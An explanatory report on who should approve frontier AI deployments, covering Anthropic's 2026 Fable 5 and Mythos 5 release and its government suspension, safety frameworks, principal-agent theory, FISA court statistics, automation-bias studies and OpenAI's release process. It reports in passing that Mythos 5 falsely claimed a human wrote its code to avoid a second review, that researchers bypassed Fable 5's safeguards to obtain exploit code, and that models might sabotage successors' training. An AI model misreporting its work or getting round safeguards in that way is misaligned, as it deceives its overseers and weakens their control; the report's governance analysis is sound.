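# Who should approve risky AI deployments: technical staff, executives, boards or independent bodies

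## What approving an AI deployment involves

Approving an AI deployment means deciding that an AI system may go into use, either internally for an organisation's own work or externally by customers or the public. Approval authority is the power to make that decision. Most people who work on a deployment do not have it; they test the system, advise, or learn the outcome afterwards. Who should have it matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gives the reason: a developer that sets a limit on acceptable risk is often setting it for the rest of society.

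### One release, from the first tests to the veto

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of those safeguards, went only to a few vetted partners who defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the two models, describes most of the process that led to that decision.

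Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests and brought in outsiders for some. METR, an independent evaluator, assessed the model's ability to automate AI research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, measured its hacking skills and attacked its safeguards. Biologists and chemists tested whether it could help someone build a weapon. In one test, a harmless substitute for building a weapon, six teams had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired an AI expert with a biologist who had a doctorate. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams.

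Experts inside the company then wrote up the findings, and colleagues criticised the draft. The crop-disease result was relevant to their hardest question, whether the model could substitute for the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The company concluded that the model could not, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It still added classifiers for advanced biology to Fable 5.

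The papers went next to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety policy and made the final decision on how the new model changed the company's assessment of risk. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect a month after the release, this officer also approves deployment decisions that rest on such assessments, and shares the final decision on the company's regular Risk Reports with the chief executive. Some companies separate recommending from approving. At OpenAI, according to its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the leadership accepts or rejects them.

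Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, receive each Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. Their ordinary role is therefore oversight, which means watching and questioning how others decide. Their own approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models pose the danger anyway. Assurance is the independent checking of procedure and evidence. An outside reviewer does the procedural half about once a year, checking whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether its decisions were good.

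The US government stopped the release three days later, after nobody in this chain had done so. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used national-security export controls to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the two models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

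A report by Amazon researchers prompted the directive. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details, and argued that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a clear process set out in statute. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code. These claims come from an interested party, though Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that government researchers tested the safeguards and thought them extremely strong.

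On 26 June the department let a small group of defenders use Mythos 5 again, but its letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The controls ended on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that OpenAI had also received a request to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A veto is the power to stop a deployment that others have approved, and in June 2026 the effective veto was held outside the company.

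### Thresholds, frameworks and safety cases

The weapons question in the Fable 5 decision came from the company's safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need for a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as above the lower threshold and below the higher one.

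Where such a threshold falls depends on its wording. In April 2026, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the higher threshold depended on whether a model could "significantly help" a capable team. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, many models already did this by making such people more productive. It thought this reading missed the real danger and said it would probably revise the text. By June the test was whether a model could substitute for scarce experts. The change is defensible, because a threshold that every model crosses doesn't help an approver tell models apart. But whoever can rewrite the threshold shares the authority to approve deployments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes and the board approves them.

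A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this structure to assess misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Its conclusion rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the company has considered the threats that matter. An approver with doubts can ask which claim is weakest and what evidence supports it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* supplements evidence from tests with outside research, expert advice, experience with models already in use and investigations of serious incidents.

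METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. In it, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI followed on 18 December, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to write their own frameworks, and four more joined later.

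By December 2025, twelve developers had published frontier AI safety policies. METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers still write the contents. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It declined to commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

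### The decisions that need approval

The June release combined two decisions, a limited release to vetted partners and a general release to everyone. A company can approve one and not the other for the same model. Two months earlier, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to a small number of partners but withheld it from general release because of its hacking skills, though its safety framework did not require this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the company still does something similar with its newest models, pairing a public version that has more safeguards with one that has fewer for approved organisations.

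Before deployment, someone also has to decide whether to keep training a model that already looks dangerous, since thieves can steal it or it can do damage during testing, before any customer sees it. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its highest threshold, "Critical", whatever the plans for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company had paused advanced training, and that closer monitoring would add 20% to the computing overhead of development.

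Internal use comes next, and it now matters as much as release. The UK government warned in 2023 that a model could cause harm while only its developer was using it. AI companies now give their newest models large amounts of real work, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. The worst possibility, described in Anthropic's policy, is that a misaligned model inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence that people use to judge its safety. Smaller failures have already happened. Anthropic's list of shortcomings for Mythos 5 includes a case in which the model tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review.

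Internal use also starts before outsiders can object. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public read about it. The company first held the model back for a 24-hour alignment review, which it had never done before. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card's alignment chapter, reports that about a dozen strands of testing in the review found no coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviours, which the company discovered only by monitoring internal use. One day's review was better than none, but approving internal use was still partly a decision to find out how the model would behave by using it.

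A hospital, bank or police force that buys an AI system also has to approve its own use of it. The buyer usually knows less about the system than the developer does, but more about the people it will affect. The developer's approval is not enough, because customers use models in ways that developers never planned for.

### Who could hold the authority

Technical staff are the best qualified by knowledge to approve a deployment, and their advantage is growing. Anthropic acknowledged in April that Mythos Preview had become too capable for many of its objectively scored tests, so the company relied more on trends and on the impressions of staff who used the model. Outsiders cannot easily recheck those impressions. But approval also means weighing benefits against harm to strangers, a judgment on which engineers have no special standing, and people who have spent months building a model may badly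 want to release it.

General executives have the authority to carry out their decisions. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which no tester could have ordered. Executives also face the most direct pressure from revenue and competitors. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. That may well be true, but it is also the first argument an executive who wanted to launch would use.

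A board can dismiss the executives, and its members are not responsible for running the launch. However, the board gets most of its information from those executives, and if it learns of a decision after it has been made, it can only try to reverse it.

Elected officials answer to people who bear the risk but were never customers, and they can force an unwilling company to stop. But they may act on weak evidence or for political reasons. If Anthropic's account of the June order is right, officials withdrew a product worldwide over a minor flaw and gave the company only verbal evidence of it. The government may have had grounds it could not disclose, but that is also a problem with leaving the decision to officials.

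An outside body, such as a regulator or an auditor, earns nothing from a launch and can hold every company to the same standard. Anthropic itself thinks it would likely be best for third parties to judge developers' safety arguments. But suitable reviewers are scarce. Anthropic's criteria for them include experience testing for dangerous capabilities, incentives to be candid and no financial interest in the company, and it acknowledges that no well-established organisations do this work yet. People also tend to blame an outside body for harm it lets through but seldom for benefits it delays, which can make it too cautious.

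### Five questions about any approver

The people with the right to approve a deployment may not be the ones who effectively control the decision, so the approver's job title reveals little about how the decision is made. Five questions reveal more, and they apply to a space agency, a drug regulator or a ministry as well as to an AI company.

1. Does the approver understand the evidence? The system card for the June release runs to more than 300 pages. An approver who cannot follow such material has to accept someone else's judgement, and approval without a review that could have changed the outcome is rubber-stamping.

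2. What does the approver gain or lose? A delay may cost an executive revenue and a minister a deadline, while the harm from a bad approval may fall on other people years later. For a regulator the incentives can run the other way.

3. Who controls the information and the approver's job? The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who judges evidence that colleagues have prepared. Anthropic's policy offers some protection by letting staff report breaches anonymously and by sending complaints about the officer to at least one board member.

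4. Can the approver really stop the deployment? The Commerce Department stopped one in an evening. The team that reviewed Mythos Preview before internal use stood between the model and the staff who wanted it, but had a single day in which to find a reason to say no.

5. Who answers for a mistake? Answering can mean losing a job, an election or a court case. When experts write the evidence, an officer signs, a board hears later and an annual reviewer checks only the procedure, each of them can point to somebody else.

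## Why those who sign often follow those who advise

An approver who cannot follow the evidence still has to give an answer. Refusing everything would stop the organisation's work, and overruling the experts on a hunch could easily make things worse. So it is often sensible to accept whatever the better-informed adviser proposes. The adviser then makes the decision that the approver signs, even if both are diligent and honest.

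### The informed subordinate and the uninformed superior

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave the standard economic account of why those who sign often follow those who advise. It distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior holds formal authority and a subordinate looks for projects to propose. There are at least three candidate projects, which look identical until somebody studies them, and some are so bad that neither person wants to pick one at random.

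The superior gains B if her favourite project goes ahead. The subordinate gains a private benefit b, such as a career opportunity or an easier job, if his does. Their interests partly overlap, so she can expect a fraction α of B from his favourite, and he can expect a fraction β of b from hers.

Both then decide how hard to study the projects. The superior's effort gives her a probability E of learning what every project would bring, and the subordinate's effort gives him a probability e. Raising either probability costs time and trouble. There are three possible outcomes:

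1. With probability E, the superior is informed. She picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate wants.
2. With probability (1 − E)e, only the subordinate is informed. He proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because on average it is worth αB to her, while a project she picked herself might be a disaster.
3. Otherwise neither of them knows enough, and nothing goes ahead.

Before subtracting the cost of each person's own effort, the superior can therefore expect EB + (1 − E)eαB, and the subordinate can expect Eβb + (1 − E)eb. In the second outcome, the subordinate has the real authority. The superior could overrule him at any moment, but doing so would be against her interests.

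If the superior checks more to remedy this, the subordinate has less reason to find things out. His research affects the outcome only when she is uninformed, so extra effort is worth (1 − E)b to him, which falls as E rises. Suppose that α is 0.6 and that his best choice of effort is 1 − E. If she has a 20% chance of being informed, he has an 80% chance, and she can expect 58.4% of B. If she doubled her chance to 40% and he kept his at 80%, she could expect 68.8%. But he cuts his effort to 60%, so she can expect only 61.6%, and she also has to spend more time checking. Giving him formal authority would make him work harder, but she would lose control of the decision.

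Aghion and Tirole note that this result applies only when people are searching for something nobody could specify in advance. Where both sides already know what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, closer checking makes the subordinate behave better. An AI safety team does both kinds of work. Checking whether testers ran every test in the safety framework should improve compliance, but second-guessing each exploratory test might lead them to try fewer.

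The model also assumes that an uninformed superior would prefer any project her subordinate might seriously propose to none. That is doubtful for a dangerous AI system, since a bad release could be far worse than none. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the plausible projects would harm the superior. She can then use her formal authority without understanding everything, by refusing to sign until the subordinate gives her evidence that rules out the harmful project.

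This requires hard information, which the other person can verify. Soft information is only a suggestion. Anthropic partly relied on staff impressions for Claude Mythos Preview. These are closer to soft information, so an executive who asked for proof would have had trouble getting it.

Several ordinary conditions shift real authority towards subordinates. Superiors have little time to examine a decision when they have too many to make or when it is urgent. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who first get involved when the annual report arrives usually have to accept it. A subordinate may also withhold information if he expects to gain more from getting his own way than from letting a well-informed superior choose.

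### Adding a second reviewer

Organisations often respond to weak review by adding another reviewer. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how an organisation's structure combines these errors. A project needs every reviewer's approval in a hierarchy, but only one reviewer's approval in a polyarchy. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the theory to committees, which can require any level of agreement in between.

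Suppose that each reviewer catches 70% of unsafe AI systems and passes 90% of safe ones. The results depend heavily on the rule:

| Whose approval the system needs | Unsafe systems let through | Safe systems passed |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 30% | 90% |
| Either of two independent reviewers | 51% | 99% |
| Both of two independent reviewers | 9% | 81% |
| At least two of three independent reviewers | 21.6% | 97.2% |
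| Both of two, when the second copies the first in 80% of cases | 25.8% | 88.2% |

When both reviewers must approve, an unsafe system passes only if both miss the danger, which happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. A safe system also needs both approvals, so it passes in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. Majority of three is the only rule here that improves on a single reviewer in both columns, but it needs two more people and still passes more than a fifth of unsafe systems.

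The value of the second approval depends on the stakes. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe, two independent reviewers who must both approve stop 21 more unsafe systems than a single reviewer would, but they also block 81 more safe ones. The second approval is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe system does more than about four times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That is probably true for a model that might help someone build a weapon, but probably not for one that sometimes gives bad cooking advice.

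Copying removes most of the protection. In the 80% of cases where the second reviewer copies the first, 30% of unsafe systems get through. In the other 20%, the reviewers are independent and 9% get through, so the total is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 9% = 25.8%. Every file still has two signatures, but the second reviewer stops only about four extra unsafe systems out of 100, compared with 21 for an independent reviewer.

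Executives can follow their advisers without deliberately copying them. Two executives who read the same summary from the same team will tend to miss the same things. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, compared the problem to building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Engineers can do this with enough parts, but complete reliability would take an infinite number. For a real organisation, the quality and independence of a few reviewers therefore matter more than adding signatories.

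### What a high approval rate can hide

Approvers who mostly follow advice will approve nearly everything, but a high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because applicants may fix or withdraw weak proposals before anyone counts them. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may monitor particular people for foreign intelligence, usually after hearing only from the government. It illustrates the problem because two offices count its decisions differently.

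The Department of Justice (2026) counts final applications. In 2025 the court approved all 250 that requested electronic surveillance and modified the orders in eight. The courts' own administrators count from the proposed application, which the government normally has to submit at least seven days before it wants a ruling. By their count, the court received 257 proposals for electronic surveillance or physical searches, of which it granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The court therefore approved 100% of applications by the first count and intervened in 39% by the second, although the two counts cover almost the same cases.

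Walton (2013), then the surveillance court's presiding judge, described its review process in letters to the Senate. A lawyer on the court's staff reads the proposal, calls the government with questions and writes an analysis of any weaknesses. The judge reads both documents and forms a preliminary view, which the lawyer passes on to the government. The government can then add facts, accept conditions, ask for a hearing or drop the application. Between July and September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters, though Walton admitted that deciding what to count was sometimes a judgment call. He also noted that judges refused only five of 13,593 applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012, an even lower rate than the surveillance court's.

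Changes in counting can also make a court look stricter. According to The Washington Times (2018), the court rejected 21 applications in roughly 40 years, then denied 26 in full and 50 in part in 2017 alone. Part of the jump probably comes from the new counting method, which includes proposals that the government withdrew after a warning, though the judges may also have become tougher.

A high rate of modification does not prove careful review either. The law professor Stephen Vladeck, quoted by CIO in 2013, called the data "practically useless" unless we know what kind of pushback it reflects. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts defines a substantive modification broadly, so that shortening an order or adding a reporting requirement counts, as does changing the target of surveillance. Yet its count is also too low in one respect, because it omits cases in which the judge's questions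 led the government to add evidence without changing the proposed order.

The court's main weakness is that it depends on the applicant for its facts. In an audit completed in 2021, the Justice Department's inspector general looked at 29 approved applications relating to "U.S. persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents. The department found 209 errors in them and considered four material. The FBI was supposed to keep a file supporting each factual statement, but it could not find the original file for four of the 29 applications. Lawfare objected that most of the mistakes were technical and that none affected a ruling. That is a fair defence of the rulings, but the judges had approved all 29 applications without learning of the errors, and reading the applications more closely would not have revealed most of the errors.

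### How often approvers intervene

Company boards rarely let outsiders see how they decide. For *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) obtained a year of minutes, from between 2007 and 2009, for companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. An NBER summary of an early version, also titled *What Do Boards Really Do?*, lists nine companies, 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, while a summary by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach lists eleven companies.

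The boards saw only one option for 99% of the issues they discussed, and disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues and took an initiative on 8.1%. Boards look passive by these measures but fairly active when counted by meeting, since in 63% of meetings they asked for more information or an update, took an initiative, or did not vote in line with the chief executive.

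The 3.3% has the same weakness as the surveillance court's approval rate, because executives may drop plans that they expect directors to reject. The 99% is harder to dismiss. A board that sees one option can only accept it, refuse it or send it back, and management has already discarded the alternatives. These were state-controlled companies in one country, so directors elsewhere may behave differently.

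A study of a Los Angeles court provides better evidence about accuracy, because the researchers later checked the decisions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in which the defendant never responded, so nobody argued against the claim. The files average 55 pages, and the court's lawyers must verify more than a dozen requirements in each case. They spend about four minutes per case. Law students trained by the researchers took 14.1 minutes.

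Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them, for example because the claim was too old. It should have awarded less in 10%, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first. These lawyers knew the law and had no stake in the outcome, but they had too little time, which is the overload that Aghion and Tirole describe.

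Governments increasingly put people in a similar position by requiring officials to oversee algorithms. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with the research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they follow bad advice and often make decisions worse when they overrule an algorithm. Some judges, for instance, have departed from risk scores in ways that harmed defendants. Green worries more that a human signature makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor avoid blame. His review is persuasive about the policies' lack of evidence, but less persuasive as a general verdict on human review, because results vary a great deal with the task.

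### Experiments with AI advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI product was fictitious and the researchers made its suggestions wrong unusually often, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals.

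Measures of overall performance can also hide deference. In the experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who worked without recommendations stayed cautious about saying yes. Those who received recommendations became more willing to say yes, even though their overall performance looked the same. Expertise helped people tell good cases from bad ones but did not prevent this shift. An institution that judges its approvers only by how often they are right could miss the shift, which matters because wrong approvals are the most serious errors when a system is dangerous.

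The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

Approving an AI agent's actions seems to be no easier. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided whether to allow individual actions by an AI agent, including seven that went beyond what its task required. The 34 people in the basic condition approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. Participants who had first written their own permission rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were still asked about. This comparison was exploratory, and it does not prove that writing rules made people careless, because their rules determined which actions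 they saw. But even 40.3% is a high rate for a safeguard that relies on human approval.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, in nine studies and no sign of it in four. In all four studies without it, the participants were experts doing tasks from their own work. Several of the other nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake. The survey's explanation, that many participants had no reason to check the advice properly, is plausible. But many of the radiologists followed wrong advice even though they were experts doing their own kind of work.

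Soldiers may be better than civilians at judging advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a military target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The cadets were less prone than 702 members of the public both to following bad algorithmic advice and to rejecting good advice. Their training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove it, and no lives depended on the answers.

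Approvers can also err by rejecting correct advice, so those who overrule advisers more often are not necessarily better. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

Human review can improve AI output even when the review is imperfect. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruitment, a measure of gender fairness reached at most 0.699 for the AI's recommendations alone and 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them. *For the record* (2026), a review of machine-drafted medical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to catch, because the clinician had to notice that something was missing. Anyone approving an AI release from a written assessment faces the same difficulty,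 since a well-written document gives few clues about tests that were never run.

### What reduces deference, and where it fails

Having to justify a decision should make approvers think harder, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. But institutions often require reasons for only one of the two answers, yes or no. When a judge on the surveillance court is inclined to deny a final application, the court has to prepare a written statement of reasons. To approve an ordinary one, the judge can sign the order that the government drafted, which makes approving easier than denying. For applications to run whole surveillance programmes, the law requires a written opinion even when the judge approves, which is a better example to follow for a decision as consequential as releasing a frontier model.

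Written reasons fail when the people who want the approval also draft them. Green's proposal tries to address this by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to show that using it is appropriate and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case. This would be slow, and much of the evidence about a frontier model's dangerous abilities is too sensitive to publish, so the proposal suits a benefits agency better than a weapons test.

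Independent evidence addresses the problem more directly. The Los Angeles researchers built an AI assistant that checks each legal requirement and links its advice to highlighted passages in the source documents. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it, though some still followed its advice when it was wrong. The links probably help because readers can check a quotation in seconds, whereas a fluent explanation only gives them more reason to agree.

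But links back to the file cannot show what the applicant left out of it. The surveillance court can appoint outside lawyers to argue points that the government might not raise. In 2024, a year with 352 applications, it and its appeal court made seven such appointments. These lawyers mostly address difficult questions of law and would not normally find a false statement in an FBI file. Getting truly separate evidence means paying someone else to investigate, and Aghion and Tirole's result suggests that the original team may then investigate less. In two studies of people judging answers from an AI that was usually right, *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that it was hard to give those people useful help.

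A record of disagreement lets later reviewers see earlier objections. The surveillance court keeps the staff lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes, so the next judge to see a renewal knows about earlier problems. The US drug regulator goes further by making its outside advisers' votes public. Such records help only if people are willing to write down their objections. The court's lawyers work for the judge and don't answer to the government, but a safety tester's objection may delay a colleague's launch, and the managers responsible for that launch may also decide whether the tester is promoted.

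*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating the people who oversee an AI system from those who benefit when its output is approved. An experiment with pollution auditors in India found that it also matters who pays the reviewer. The 2026 paper also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks so that they stay alert. In AI safety, though, a new reviewer may need weeks to learn what the old one knew.

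### Signs of rubber-stamping that an outsider could measure

The most useful records would cover each proposal from first draft to approval, listing what changed, who asked for the change and whether the approver delayed or refused anything. If proposals never change before they are approved, either the first drafts are excellent or the approval is a formality. The surveillance court's categories are a reasonable template if they separate new reporting requirements from narrower permissions. An AI company could publish the same counts for its releases, including launches it dropped after an internal warning.

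Review time is easier to check, because an outsider can work it out from staffing and caseload, as the Los Angeles researchers did. Four minutes is too little for 55 pages. For an AI release, the relevant period is from the day the approver received the final test results to the day of the decision. An approver who received the 300-page system card for Claude Fable 5 the night before the decision could not have reviewed it. A long interval may only mean that the document sat in a queue, so it also helps to know how many questions the approver asked and how many options the staff presented.

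How often two reviewers agree can help show whether the second is copying the first. In the earlier example, two independent reviewers would agree on 58% of unsafe systems, because both catch the danger in 49% of cases and both miss it in 9%. If the second copied the first 80% of the time, they would agree on 91.6%. Excellent reviewers would also agree often, so the comparison needs cases where someone already knows the right answer.

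The same difficulty affects the law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's rules on human oversight, points out that nobody can show that advice wrongly influenced a decision without knowing the correct decision. To get round this, an auditor can re-examine a random sample of approved cases, which is how researchers found that 4% of the Los Angeles judgments should never have existed. Or the institution can plant known errors and count how many the approver catches, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes. Reviewers who know about the planted errors may look harder only for a while, so the planting has to continue. The same paper suggests tracking whether people accept more as they tire.

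Approvers can also record a provisional answer before they see the recommendation, as the West Point cadets did. The share who then switch to wrong advice is a direct measure of deference, and the share who drop their own wrong answers shows how much the advice helps.

Most of these measures require access to drafts, logs or staff, which an institution that rubber-stamps decisions has little reason to provide. The surveillance court's fuller figures exist because Congress passed a law in 2015 requiring the courts' administrators to publish them every year, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* explains.

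## How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on a release. A group of senior staff advises him, and the board can reverse his decision. The rules are in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025.

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three abilities that could lead to it: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds: "High", for models that make an existing danger significantly worse, and "Critical", for models that create a new kind of danger.

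### From test results to a decision

A model normally goes through five steps before release:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study by outsiders.
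3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests, or proposes safer conditions.
5. Altman or his delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to release the model.

The Safety Advisory Group has little independence from the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without the group's participation. OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". This rule sensibly prevents advisers from gaining an unintended veto by delaying their advice indefinitely, but it also lets an executive who expects unfavorable advice decide before receiving it.

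The group has more power over the early steps. It settles unclear cases about which models the framework covers, and if it finds that a model has crossed no threshold, nobody has to write a Safeguards Report. Altman then has very little to question. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the group has considerable real authority over models it clears but much less over models it wants to hold back.

The group's instructions also favour release. It should keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, and it considers the danger that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise.

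Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a major release but not the recommendation, so outsiders usually can't tell whether Altman followed it.

A second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, exists to satisfy Californian and European law. It sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, but refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment.

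California can penalise OpenAI for failing to follow the legal document. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, complains that this document leaves out several promises in the older one, including one to stop developing a model that reaches Critical. OpenAI describes the legal document as a baseline and says it will keep using both. Still, an executive who ignored the Safety Advisory Group would probably be breaking a company policy rather than a law.

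### A framework due for replacement

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The announcement came after its models had hacked another company and its next model, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for hacking, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). eWeek reported that the company considered the original framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. But OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and version 2 appears to be the latest OpenAI has published.

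In the meantime, OpenAI has described new practices in separate posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, ideally with a full safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that each new level of ability makes AI models harder to predict than a reactor or an aircraft.

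OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Researchers keep models in training off the live internet and have their strongest models continually test the barriers. If someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

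A safety case requires somebody to explain why a model's remaining problems are tolerable, while a simple test lets the model go ahead unless somebody finds a problem. But the only published rules on who decides still date from April 2025, and they leave the decision with the chief executive. Outsiders now see more of the process because OpenAI began a pilot in November with embedded assessors from four organisations.

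### Missed reviews and an uninformed board

OpenAI's process works only if executives send models for review and tell the board about them. In 2022 and 2023 they didn't always do so. Much of the testimony about this comes from a May 2026 trial in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who later started the rival company xAI, accused Altman and others of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. Several witnesses had left OpenAI on bad terms or helped Musk's case, so their accounts may be biased, but they were also well placed to know what happened.

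OpenAI and Microsoft, its main commercial partner, were meant to review models before use through a joint Deployment Safety Board. In the first episode, in 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's clearance. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the model was not a huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones.

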